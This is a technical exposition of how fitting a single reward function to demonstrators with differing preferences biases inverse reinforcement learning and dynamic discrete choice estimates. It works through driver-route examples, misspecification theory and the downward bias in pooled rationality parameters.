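# Biases from fitting one reward function to demonstrators who want different things

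## How rewards are inferred from behavior, and what pooling assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring what people want from records of what they do. The analyst assumes that the behavior was a fairly good way for people to get what they wanted, and estimates those wants as a reward function, a rule that scores states and actions. Economists have done nearly the same thing since the 1980s as part of structural estimation, in which they estimate the preferences in a model of optimal choice. In both fields, the data usually come from many people, and the analyst often fits one reward function to all of them.

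An analyst has a file of car trips across a city. Half of the drivers were hurrying and half were trying to save fuel, but the file records only positions, speeds and turns. Fitting one reward function to all the trips, called a pooled fit, treats them as if they came from a single driver whose preferences never change. The drivers are the demonstrators, and they belong to two types, which are groups whose members share a reward function. Economists use the term unobserved heterogeneity for lasting differences between people that the data do not record.

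### From rewards to choices

Both fields describe repeated decisions with a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two literatures, describes its parts. The process has states $s$ (where the car is, how much fuel is left) and actions $a$ (turn, carry on). The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$ scores that action in that state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy, while the inverse problem starts from observed behavior and infers the reward.

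Analysts often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, so estimating the reward means estimating the weights $\theta$. For the car trips, the features might be minutes spent and liters burned, both with negative weights. A driver in a hurry puts a heavy weight on minutes, while one trying to save fuel puts a heavy weight on liters.

Perfect optimizers would make this awkward. As Rawat and Rust point out, the best policy almost always picks one action in each state with certainty, so a model of perfect optimizers cannot explain two people who do different things in the same state. The usual remedy is the softmax choice rule:

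$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use the rationality parameter $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and one is better by one unit of value. The driver takes the better road 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$, and the probability of taking the worse road approaches zero as $\beta$ grows without limit.

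With probabilities in hand, the analyst can score a guess about $\theta$ against the file. If driver $i$ took action $a_{it}$ in state $s_{it}$ at step $t$, the likelihood of all the trajectories is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})$$

The analyst guesses $\theta$, solves the decision process to get $Q$, uses $Q$ to compute the choice probabilities, and multiplies together the probabilities of every choice the drivers made. The analyst then adjusts $\theta$ and repeats these steps until the product is as large as possible.

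Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached the same place by a different road, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It begins with feature expectations, the average discounted amounts of each feature that a policy collects. Many policies would reproduce the demonstrators' average minutes and liters. Ziebart's principle is to take the most random of them, since any other would build in structure that the data do not call for:

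$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mu_D$$

$H(\pi)$ is causal entropy, which measures the randomness in the choice of actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that ordinary entropy over whole trajectories would also count randomness in the environment, such as traffic lights. The solution to the constrained problem is a softmax policy, where $\theta$ appears as the multipliers on the constraints. Rawat and Rust show that maximizing the likelihood amounts to the same matching of averages.

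The term $\mu_D$ is the demonstrators' discounted minutes and liters, averaged over every trajectory in the file. Once the analyst has computed it, the rest of the fit does not use information about who drove which trip.

### The same model in economics

Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice. The person receives $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a taste shock that the person knows and the analyst does not. A driver might avoid the ring road today because she wants a quiet street for a phone call. She picks the best option given her shocks, and her choices look random only to the analyst, who can't see those shocks.

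The softmax rule then follows from one assumption about the shocks, namely that they are independent draws from the Gumbel (or type I extreme value) distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Each option has total value $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The probability that all of them fall below $x$ is a product, and the product collapses:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x - Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big)$$

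So the value of the best option also has a Gumbel distribution, centered on $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ apart from a constant. The probability that a particular option is best is $e^{Q(s,a)} / \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$, which is the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$. A person who maximizes average value plus the entropy of her choices also chooses with these probabilities, and the maximum of that sum is again $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

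Kang (2026) states this as a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and entropy has a weight of one, then the two models share the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories, so they cannot be told apart with any amount of such data. Rawat and Rust call the models only "nearly isomorphic", because the match depends on the economists' assumptions about shocks. The equivalence also does not hold for every softmax method in machine learning. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (2007), for example, applies the softmax rule to values computed as if there would be no later shocks.

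The assumption that each decision brings a new shock, independent of earlier ones, matters a good deal for the mixed file. A phone call can be a shock, but a lasting tendency to hurry can't, because it would affect every decision that driver makes. Any lasting trait of a driver that the state does not record has to go into $r$, and a pooled fit has one $r$ for all drivers.

Economists mostly use the inferred reward to predict what people will do, and how well off they will be, under a government policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust's example is Denmark, where taxes on new cars are among the highest in the world and have varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate lowering the tax on cars while raising the tax on fuel. Machine learning researchers more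 often use the reward to train an agent. Engineers working on Google Maps inferred a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. The same faulty reward could do quite different amounts of harm in the two fields, because an economist forecasting the effect of a fuel tax has to know how many people would change their habits, while an engineer building a self-driving car may need only one acceptable way to drive.

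### One reward or several

The likelihood above is the pooled one, since every driver in it has the same $\theta$. If there are $K$ types, with type $k$ making up a share $\rho_k$ of the drivers and having its own weights $\theta_k$, the likelihood changes. Here are the two together:

$$L_{\text{pooled}} = \prod_{i} \prod_t \pi_{\theta}(a_{it}|s_{it}) \qquad\quad L_{\text{mixture}} = \prod_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k \prod_t \pi_{\theta_k}(a_{it}|s_{it})$$

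The pooled likelihood is the mixture likelihood under the assumption $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = \dots = \theta_K$, which removes the sum over types. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) sets up the economists' mixture, in which each unit in the data has one permanent type. With only one type, the model reduces to the standard one.

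A single policy and a mixture of policies can assign very different probabilities to the same driver's record. Suppose that hurrying drivers take a fast road on 90% of trips and fuel savers take it on 10%, with equal numbers of each, so that half of all trips in the file use the fast road. One driver made ten trips, all on the fast road. If everyone follows a single policy that uses the fast road half the time, this record has a probability of $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand. Under the mixture, its probability is $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{10}$, or about 17%. But if the file held only one trip per driver, both models would give the fast road a probability of 50%, so distinguishing them requires several choices by the same driver.

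Researchers tend to pool demonstrators without justifying it. Kang's introduction gives the examples of workers choosing between jobs, customers redeeming coupons and physicians choosing treatments, and allows for data from "one or more experts", but a page later the formal dataset comes from a single expert policy. This is normal practice and makes the theory much simpler. Pooling also saves computation, since Chen and colleagues note that with a mixture the analyst must solve the decision problem again for each type in every round of estimation.

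Still, both fields had methods for fitting mixtures by 2011. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) considers a driver who goes to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another, leaving trajectories that aren't labeled by intention. It uses the expectation–maximization algorithm. Given the current guesses about the rewards, the algorithm computes the probability that each trajectory came from each intention. It then re-estimates every reward with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities, updates each intention's share, and repeats both steps. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) adapts the same algorithm to the economists' models.

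Models differ in what they assign a type to. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues assign an intention to each trajectory, so one person can have several. Chen and colleagues assign each unit one type for the whole sample, while Arcidiacono and Miller also allow the type to change over time. If a driver hurries on weekdays and drives slowly on Sundays, a model with one fixed type per driver still pools that driver's different goals.

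### Reward, skill and planning horizon

So far the drivers have differed only in $\theta$. They could also differ in $\beta$, which is roughly skill or care, and in $\gamma$, which governs how far ahead they look. A driver who never makes the detour to a cheaper filling station may not care about the money, but she may also be careless or give little weight to later savings. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues remarked that much of the earlier work on learning from several experts assumed a common reward and let the experts differ only in reliability. That assumption allows for good and bad drivers but excludes a competent driver who wants something else.

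A short planning horizon is especially easy to mistake for a different reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fitted the softmax model to simulated demonstrators with known biases, including myopia, which means discounting the future steeply. For some rewards, the model fitted the myopic behavior closely. In some settings, including myopia with a discount factor of 0.1, every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so the fit did not show which one was true.

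Differences in horizon can help identify a reward if the analyst knows about them. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study two agents who share a reward but have different discount rates or face different dynamics, and give conditions under which their two policies together determine the reward up to a constant. Their result assumes that the agents share a reward and that the analyst sees each agent's policy separately. An analyst with an unlabeled file of trips can't see the policies separately and doesn't know whether the travelers share a reward.

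Choices alone cannot separate a demonstrator's skill, $\beta$, from the reward, because the two enter the softmax rule only as a product. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. For this reason, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the standard practice of setting $\beta$ to 1 and reading rewards in the resulting units. To estimate $\beta$ itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the analyst also needs a calibration reward function, in effect a task where the analyst already knows what the person wants.

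Choices can still reveal the ratio between weights, such as how many liters of fuel a driver would burn to save a minute. Hurrying drivers and fuel savers differ in that ratio, so an analyst can tell them apart despite the scale problem. However, a driver who cares mildly about time and fuel and chooses carefully can look the same as one who cares a great deal about both and chooses carelessly. If a pooled fit returns small weights, an analyst who has assumed a scale for the reward will interpret them as low rationality, even if no driver was careless.

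Even with the scale fixed, choices do not fully determine the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that adding $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')\,|\,s,a]$ to the reward, for any function $c$ of the state, leaves behavior unchanged, and that all rewards that produce the same behavior are related in this way. Economists usually choose among these rewards by fixing the reward of one reference action, for instance zero for staying at home. Rawat and Rust warn that if this reward is fixed wrongly, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly but can mispredict what people do once the environment changes. They also give the extreme case of the reward $\log \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of the observed choice probability, which reproduces any policy in which every action has some chance of occurring. The average behavior of a mixed crowd of drivers is also such a policy, so some reward always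 matches the crowd's choice frequencies exactly, even if no driver holds it.

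## What a single reward converges to when demonstrators differ

A single reward fitted to a small set of recorded trips can be wrong because the sample happened to include too many hurrying drivers. Recording more trips fixes this sampling error, but not the error that comes from fitting one reward to drivers who want different things. The easiest way to isolate the second error is to let the number of trips grow without limit and work out which reward the estimate converges to. Statisticians would call this the pseudo-true reward.

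### The closest single reward

Take the simplest case first, where each person chooses once from the same menu. A share $\rho_k$ of the people belong to type $k$ and choose option $a$ with probability $p_k(a)$, so the share of the whole population choosing $a$ is $\bar p(a) = \sum_k \rho_k\, p_k(a)$. As the number of people $N$ grows, the average log-likelihood of a guess $\theta$ approaches its expected value:

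$$\frac{1}{N}\log L(\theta) \;\to\; \sum_a \bar p(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. From the population's choices to the model's, it is

$$D(\bar p \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \bar p(a) \log \frac{\bar p(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} = \sum_a \bar p(a)\log \bar p(a) - \sum_a \bar p(a) \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

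The first sum on the right does not contain $\theta$, and the second is the limit of the average log-likelihood, so the $\theta$ that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the divergence. The pseudo-true reward is therefore the one whose softmax behavior is closest to the mixed population's behavior. The derivation does not require any demonstrator to have this reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) similarly describes the field's aim as finding a reward whose policy best matches observed behavior, for example as measured by this divergence averaged over states.

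The divergence is asymmetric. It weights each log ratio by how often people chose the option, so it penalizes a model heavily for giving a tiny probability to something many people do, but only lightly for giving some probability to something nobody does. A pooled fit therefore spreads probability over every type's favorites. With continuous actions such as steering angles, it can also give probability to actions between those favorites that no demonstrator took.

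Trips with many decisions add a complication, because the types do not turn up equally often in every state. If $d_k(s)$ is how often type $k$ visits state $s$, the file shows the action frequencies

$$\bar\pi(a|s) = \frac{\sum_k \rho_k\, d_k(s)\, \pi_k(a|s)}{\sum_k \rho_k\, d_k(s)}$$

and the pooled fit minimizes the divergence from $\bar\pi(\cdot|s)$ to $\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)$, averaged over all visits to all states. Suppose that 90% of hurrying drivers and 10% of fuel savers take a fast road, and that at the next junction hurrying drivers overtake 80% of the time and fuel savers 20%. With equal numbers of each type, the plain average would be 50%. But nine in ten of the drivers who reach that junction are in a hurry, so the file shows overtaking on 74% of visits. A toll on the fast road would change who reaches the junction, and with it the behavior to be fitted there, even if every driver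 still wanted exactly the same things.

Even a reward that reproduced all of these frequencies could not explain why each driver keeps making the same sort of choice. But this part of the mismatch is the same size for every $\theta$, so it does not affect which $\theta$ the fit selects.

### Matching the average

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the pseudo-true weights satisfy a simple condition. For a single choice, the limiting log-likelihood is $\sum_a \bar p(a)\,\theta\cdot\phi(a) - \log \sum_a \exp(\theta\cdot\phi(a))$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ and setting the result to zero gives

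$$\sum_a \bar p(a)\,\phi(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\phi(a)$$

The left side is the average of the features that people chose, and the right side is the average that the model would choose.

The same thing happens over many steps. With $\beta = 1$ the softmax rule gives $\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$. The derivative of $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is $\phi(s_t,a_t)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected derivative of $V(s_{t+1})$. If the analyst weights the $t$-th choice by $\gamma^t$ and adds up the derivatives along a trip, each $V$ term after the first cancels on average against its neighbor. What remains is the gradient that Rawat and Rust give, the demonstrators' feature expectations minus the model's, and at the best fit the two are equal. (A likelihood that weights every step equally matches a somewhat different average.)

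If type $k$ has feature expectations $\mu_k$, the fit uses only the demonstrators' average, $\bar\mu = \sum_k \rho_k \mu_k$. Similarly, the loss in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses only the mean features of the demonstrations in each environment. Two populations with the same $\bar\mu$ get the same weights, even if everyone in one agrees and the other is evenly split.

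Fitting a single reward to pooled demonstrations averages what the demonstrators obtained rather than their weights. The weights that would lead one person to obtain that average can be far from every demonstrator's weights.

### Two kinds of driver and three routes

Suppose drivers choose among three routes, each described by the units of time and fuel it saves. Route A has the features (1, 0), route B has (0, 1), and a middle route M has (0.6, 0.6). Half of the drivers are in a hurry and have the weights (3, 0), and half want to save fuel and have the weights (0, 3). All of them follow the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$.

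For a hurrying driver, the three routes are worth 3, 0 and 1.8. The exponentials of these values are 20.09, 1 and 6.05, which add up to 27.14. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probability that the driver chooses that route. For a fuel saver, the values of the first two routes are swapped, and so are their probabilities.

| Route | Value, hurrying | Value, saving fuel | Share, hurrying | Share, saving fuel | Share of all drivers |
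|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 3.0 | 0 | 74.0% | 3.7% | 38.9% |
| B (0, 1) | 0 | 3.0 | 3.7% | 74.0% | 38.9% |
| M (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

The population treats time and fuel alike, so the pooled fit must return two equal weights, $(w, w)$. That makes A and B worth $w$ and M worth $1.2w$. The drivers' average time saving is $0.3885 + 0.6 \times 0.2229 = 0.5223$. In the model it is $0.5 + 0.1\,\pi(M)$, so matching the averages requires $\pi(M) = 0.2229$. The ratio of M's share to A's is then 0.574, and since the model makes that ratio $e^{0.2w}$,

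$$w = \frac{\log 0.574}{0.2} \approx -2.8$$

The fitted reward is $(-2.8, -2.8)$. It describes drivers who want to waste both time and fuel, but half of the actual drivers care only about saving time and the other half only about saving fuel.

The arithmetic is correct. A single driver who put the same positive weight on time and fuel would like M best, because it saves 1.2 units in total against 1 for each of the others, and would take it more than a third of the time. The population takes M only 22% of the time, because nearly everyone prefers one of the extremes. Equal weights can produce a share that low only if they are negative.

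The error depends on how strongly the two types disagree. Keeping the routes and changing the weights from 3 to some other strength gives the following:

| Each type's weight on what it wants | Average weight | Share taking M | Pooled weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33.8% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32.9% | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 22.3% | −2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 11.9% | −6.6 |

The pooled weight approaches the average weight when tastes are very weak, and a later section covers a formal guarantee for demonstrators who want nearly the same thing. The result also depends on the routes. If M saved 0.9 of each, the pooled weights for the original drivers would be positive, at about 0.43, though still far below the average of 1.5. So the example shows that a pooled weight can be negative, but not that it usually is.

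If the city opened a bypass that saved 1.2 units of time and 1.2 of fuel, it would be worth 3.6 to every driver, more than any other route, and about 57% of them would take it. The pooled reward values the bypass at $2.4 \times (-2.8)$, or about −6.7, and predicts that 0.8% of drivers would take it. A route planner trained to maximize that reward would avoid the road that all the drivers like best.

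Suppose the analyst collects new data with the bypass open and fits again. The pooled weights become $(1.02, 1.02)$. The drivers and their tastes are the same, but the estimate has gone from $-2.8$ to $+1.0$ because there is one more road. In general, the pseudo-true reward depends on both the people and the options they had, so it can't be read as a fact about the people alone.

The second fit is not exact either, because two weights are not enough to reproduce the shares of four routes. It predicts that 16.6% of drivers take M and 13.5% take A, but the actual shares are 9.5% and 16.5%. The predicted average savings of time and fuel still match the actual averages, as they must.

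### A perfect fit that predicts badly

An economist might blame the features, and replace them with a separate number for each route. On the original three routes, this fully flexible reward can simply be the logarithm of each route's share, −0.95 for A and B and −1.50 for M. The softmax rule then returns the shares exactly. (So did the linear reward, as it happens, because two weights are enough for three shares that must add up to one. On these three routes the two models make identical predictions.)

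Then roadworks close route B. The model fitted every share perfectly before the closure, and it predicts that A will beat M by 64 to 36, the ratio of their earlier shares. Hurrying drivers prefer A to M by 77 to 23, but fuel savers prefer M to A by 86 to 14. With equal numbers of each, M actually wins by about 54 to 46.

The cause is a property of the softmax rule known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the rule, the ratio of two options' probabilities is

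$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(M)} = \exp\big(Q(A) - Q(M)\big)$$

and no other option appears in it. If B disappears, its users must divide themselves between A and M in the proportions in which everybody else already does. Each type of driver in the example obeys this. Hurrying drivers choose A over M by 3.3 to 1 whether or not B is open, and the ratio for fuel savers is 0.17 to 1 in both cases.

The population doesn't obey it, because the people who used B were mostly fuel savers, and a fuel saver who loses B goes to M. About 83% of B's users move there, while the pooled model sends 36%. In symbols, if $v_k(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to type $k$ and $Z_k$ is the sum of $\exp(v_k)$ over the options open to it, the population's ratio is

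$$\frac{\bar p(A)}{\bar p(M)} = \frac{\sum_k (\rho_k/Z_k)\, e^{v_k(A)}}{\sum_k (\rho_k/Z_k)\, e^{v_k(M)}}$$

Closing B lowers $Z$ from 27.1 to 7.0 for fuel savers but only from 27.1 to 26.1 for hurrying drivers. This gives the fuel savers' tastes more weight in the ratio, which falls from 1.74 to 0.84. A single softmax rule can match a mixture of softmax rules on any one menu but not across menus, because no fixed set of values can produce both ratios.

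This matters for methods that rely on changing the environment. For a single agent, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can settle what one environment leaves ambiguous. With the mixed drivers, the two environments contradict each other: the reward fitted to the three-route data is 0.56 units higher for A than for M, while the one fitted to the two-route data is 0.18 units lower. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect demonstrators, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal or more erratic than the learner assumes. This adds an error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short, which they note that no amount of demonstrations removes. But they assume that one nearby reward explains the demonstrator in every environment the learner can choose, and a mixed population has no such reward.

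An analyst with such data can at least notice the contradiction, but it would not prove that there are two types of driver. A single driver whose taste shocks for A and M tended to rise and fall together would also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Some reward always fits

The flexible reward matched the three shares because nothing could have stopped it. The previous section's extreme case, the reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$, works for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. To see why, suppose for a moment that the future is worth nothing, so that $Q = r$. Then the value of being in state $s$ is

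$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(\log \pi(a|s)\big) = \log \sum_a \pi(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$$

This holds in every state, so the future is worth nothing, as supposed. The softmax rule applied to $Q = \log \pi$ gives back $\pi$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the reward $\log \pi$ solves the likelihood problem whenever the analyst has not imposed a normalization, such as fixing the reward of one action.

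The trick does not depend on the soft value function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if a policy gives every action nonzero probability, its probabilities are the softmax of some $Q$, and that every $Q$ comes from some reward. For a demonstrator who plans as if she will act perfectly later, that reward is $Q$ minus the discounted value of the best next action. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, an unrestricted reward has $|S||A|$ free parameters, more than the $|S|(|A|-1)$ needed to specify a policy.

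A good fit is no evidence that the demonstrators share preferences. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows why. It first trains an ordinary classifier to predict actions from states, then solves a linear equation that turns the classifier's probabilities into a reward. If the data are pooled, the classifier learns the population's action frequencies, and the second step converts them into a reward without any information about which demonstrator took which action. The paper cautions that when people do not choose as the model assumes, the recovered reward is still well defined but need not be theirs.

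A restricted reward is more informative because it can fail to fit. With the bypass open, the linear reward overstated M's share by seven percentage points. But we can't infer the cause from the misfit alone, since leaving out a feature the drivers cared about, such as tolls, could also have produced it. The natural response is to make the reward more flexible, which removes the misfit but still fits one reward to drivers who want different things.

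The pooled reward can also fail without any change in the environment. For a single agent, the same paper proves that any reward that rationalizes the agent's policy gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. This guarantee does not extend to the pooled reward, even for a comparison as simple as sending all the drivers down A or all of them down M. The pooled reward puts A ahead by 0.56, but A is better by 1.2 for a hurrying driver and worse by 1.8 for a fuel saver. If their units are comparable, A is worse by 0.3 on average, so the pooled difference has the wrong sign. The pooled reward also ranks M last, although M is every driver's second choice.

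### General results on misspecified models

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate developed most of the theory on what happens when the analyst's model of behavior is wrong. In their framework, a demonstrator has a true reward $R^*$ and produces behavior $g(R^*)$, while the analyst believes that behavior comes from a different rule $f$. With unlimited data, the analyst arrives at some reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to this mistake if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires the rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

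For the softmax rule with ordinary $Q$ values, the weaker standard holds exactly when the demonstrator gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often, whatever the other probabilities are. The stricter standard allows only a wrong rationality parameter. For maximum-entropy models, the stricter standard allows only a wrong weight on entropy. If the model assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally, neither standard allows any mistakes.

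This framework doesn't apply directly to a mixed population, because it assumes one true reward and the population has several. We can still pick one type, take its reward as $R^*$, and treat the rest as a distortion of its behavior. In the three-route example, A and B tie for most popular, so the pooled reward has two best routes, while each type has only one. The weaker standard therefore fails for both types.

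Suppose instead that 60% of the drivers are in a hurry. A now has 46% of the trips, B has 32% and M has 22%. The pooled reward passes the weaker test for hurrying drivers, because the most popular route is also the one they like best. A planner that maximized this reward would send everyone down A, which is the best route for hurrying drivers but the wrong one for fuel savers. The pooled reward fails the stricter test even for the hurrying majority, because it ranks B above M and they prefer M. If A were closed, the planner would send them down B, the route they like least.

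Their framework also requires the analyst's model to be able to reproduce the observed behavior exactly. Skalse and Abate show that their positive results largely carry over when the reward must take a restricted form, such as a weighted sum of features, but this requirement remains. The linear fit with the bypass does not meet it, because no pair of weights reproduces the shares. Minimizing the divergence then still yields a pseudo-true reward, but these theorems do not establish how far it is from any demonstrator's reward.

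Demonstrators may plan over different horizons, but a pooled fit has to assume a single discount factor, which will be wrong for some of them. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct policy ranking, but left the question open. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers it using a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, even a tiny error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for errors in the assumed dynamics. These are worst cases over all possible rewards, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't show that a typical pooled fit is that far off.

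Skalse and Abate also show that, for any model in which behavior varies continuously with the reward, a small change in behavior can cause a large change in the inferred reward. This matters to an analyst whose demonstrators include a small minority with unusual tastes. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, where the demonstrator hardly cares what happens, and they note that such rewards may be unlikely in practice.

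A two-route example shows how much this qualification matters. Suppose 98% of drivers prefer route M to route A by one unit of reward, so 73% of them take M, and the other 2% always take A. The pooled fit puts M ahead by 0.93 instead of 1, a small error. But if the majority prefers M by only 0.01, the same 2% puts A ahead.

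## Why differences between people look like noise

In the last two-route example, 2% of drivers always took route A while the rest preferred M. A single reward fitted to all drivers can't represent the minority who prefer A. It can account for their trips only by giving every driver some chance of taking A despite preferring M, which means narrowing the reward gap between the routes or, equivalently, lowering the rationality parameter $\beta$. The minority's preference then looks like noise in everyone's choices.

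The pooled estimate of $\beta$ also tends to come out low when all the drivers want the same thing but some choose less carefully than others. An analyst therefore can't tell from a low estimate whether the drivers are careless or want different things, and the right response depends on which it is.

### Drivers who differ only in care

Suppose every driver agrees that one of two roads is better by $\Delta$ units, and driver $i$ has the rationality parameter $\beta_i$. Write $q(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so that driver $i$ takes the better road with probability $q(\beta_i \Delta)$. An analyst who knows $\Delta$ but assumes that all $m$ drivers are alike picks the single value $\hat\beta$ that reproduces the overall share:

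$$q(\hat\beta\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} q(\beta_i\Delta)$$

Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that $\hat\beta$ never exceeds the drivers' average, $\bar\beta$. The proof covers games with two strategies, where payoffs may depend on what others do. A lone driver choosing between two roads is a special case.

The proof takes a few lines. The slope of $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which gets smaller as $q$ rises above one half, so $q$ is concave for positive $x$: it keeps rising but bends downward. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a concave function's values is at most its value at the average, hence

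$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i q(\beta_i\Delta) \;\le\; q(\bar\beta\Delta)$$

The left side equals $q(\hat\beta\Delta)$, and $q$ is increasing, so $\hat\beta \le \bar\beta$. The two are equal only if all the drivers have the same $\beta$.

The size of the error depends on the gap between the roads. Here is the error for a population in which half the drivers have $\beta = 1$ and half have $\beta = 5$, so the average is 3.

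| Gap $\Delta$ | Better road, $\beta = 1$ | Better road, $\beta = 5$ | Better road, all drivers | Pooled $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 2.97 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 99.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 1.24 |

When the gap is tiny, $q(x)$ is nearly the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4}$. Averaging the probabilities is then the same as averaging the parameters, and $\hat\beta$ approaches 3. When the gap is large, the chance of a mistake is about $e^{-\beta_i\Delta}$, and nearly all the mistakes come from the least careful drivers. If they make up a share $s$ of the population and have the parameter $\beta_{\min}$, then

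$$e^{-\hat\beta\Delta} \approx s\,e^{-\beta_{\min}\Delta}, \qquad \hat\beta \approx \beta_{\min} + \frac{\log(1/s)}{\Delta}$$

For half the drivers and a gap of 3, this gives 1.23, close to the exact value. As the gap grows, it falls to 1, so the population looks like its least rational member. Golman proves this limit for the softmax rule. The upper bound on $\hat\beta$ holds for any noise whose distribution has a single peak, but he shows only that the limit for such noise lies between the smallest parameter and the geometric mean.

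Since $\hat\beta$ depends on the gap, an estimate from one choice can predict another choice badly. An analyst who estimated 1.83 at a gap of 1 would expect mistakes on 0.4% of trips at a gap of 3. The drivers would make them on 2.4%, about six times as often.

Golman proves a stronger version. For any estimate from one two-strategy game and any other positive number, some mix of rationality parameters fits the first game exactly and yields the other number in a second game. He illustrates this with a published experiment in which 90% of subjects chose the better of two options when the payoffs differed by 1, which gives an estimate of about 2.2. Half the subjects could have had a parameter of about 1.4 and the other half a parameter of about 461. If the experimenters had divided all the payoffs by 100, the same people would have produced an estimate of about 108. That particular population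 is implausible, and the theorem doesn't claim that every population behaves this way, but it does show that the first estimate alone sets no limit on the second.

In a companion paper, *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (2011), Golman shows that a population can nearly always be modeled as a single imagined person who behaves like the whole population in every game. But this person does not follow the softmax rule, even if every member of the population does. With enough options, this person's noise can't be independent from one option to the next.

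### More than two options

For more than two options, Golman relied on simulation. In 8,013 simulated games, the pooled parameter fell below the population average just over 93% of the time, and on a typical run it was 85% of the average. He attributes the exceptions to feedback between players, because in a game the estimated behavior also changes the estimated payoffs. When he held the payoffs fixed in further trials, the pooled parameter was always below the average.

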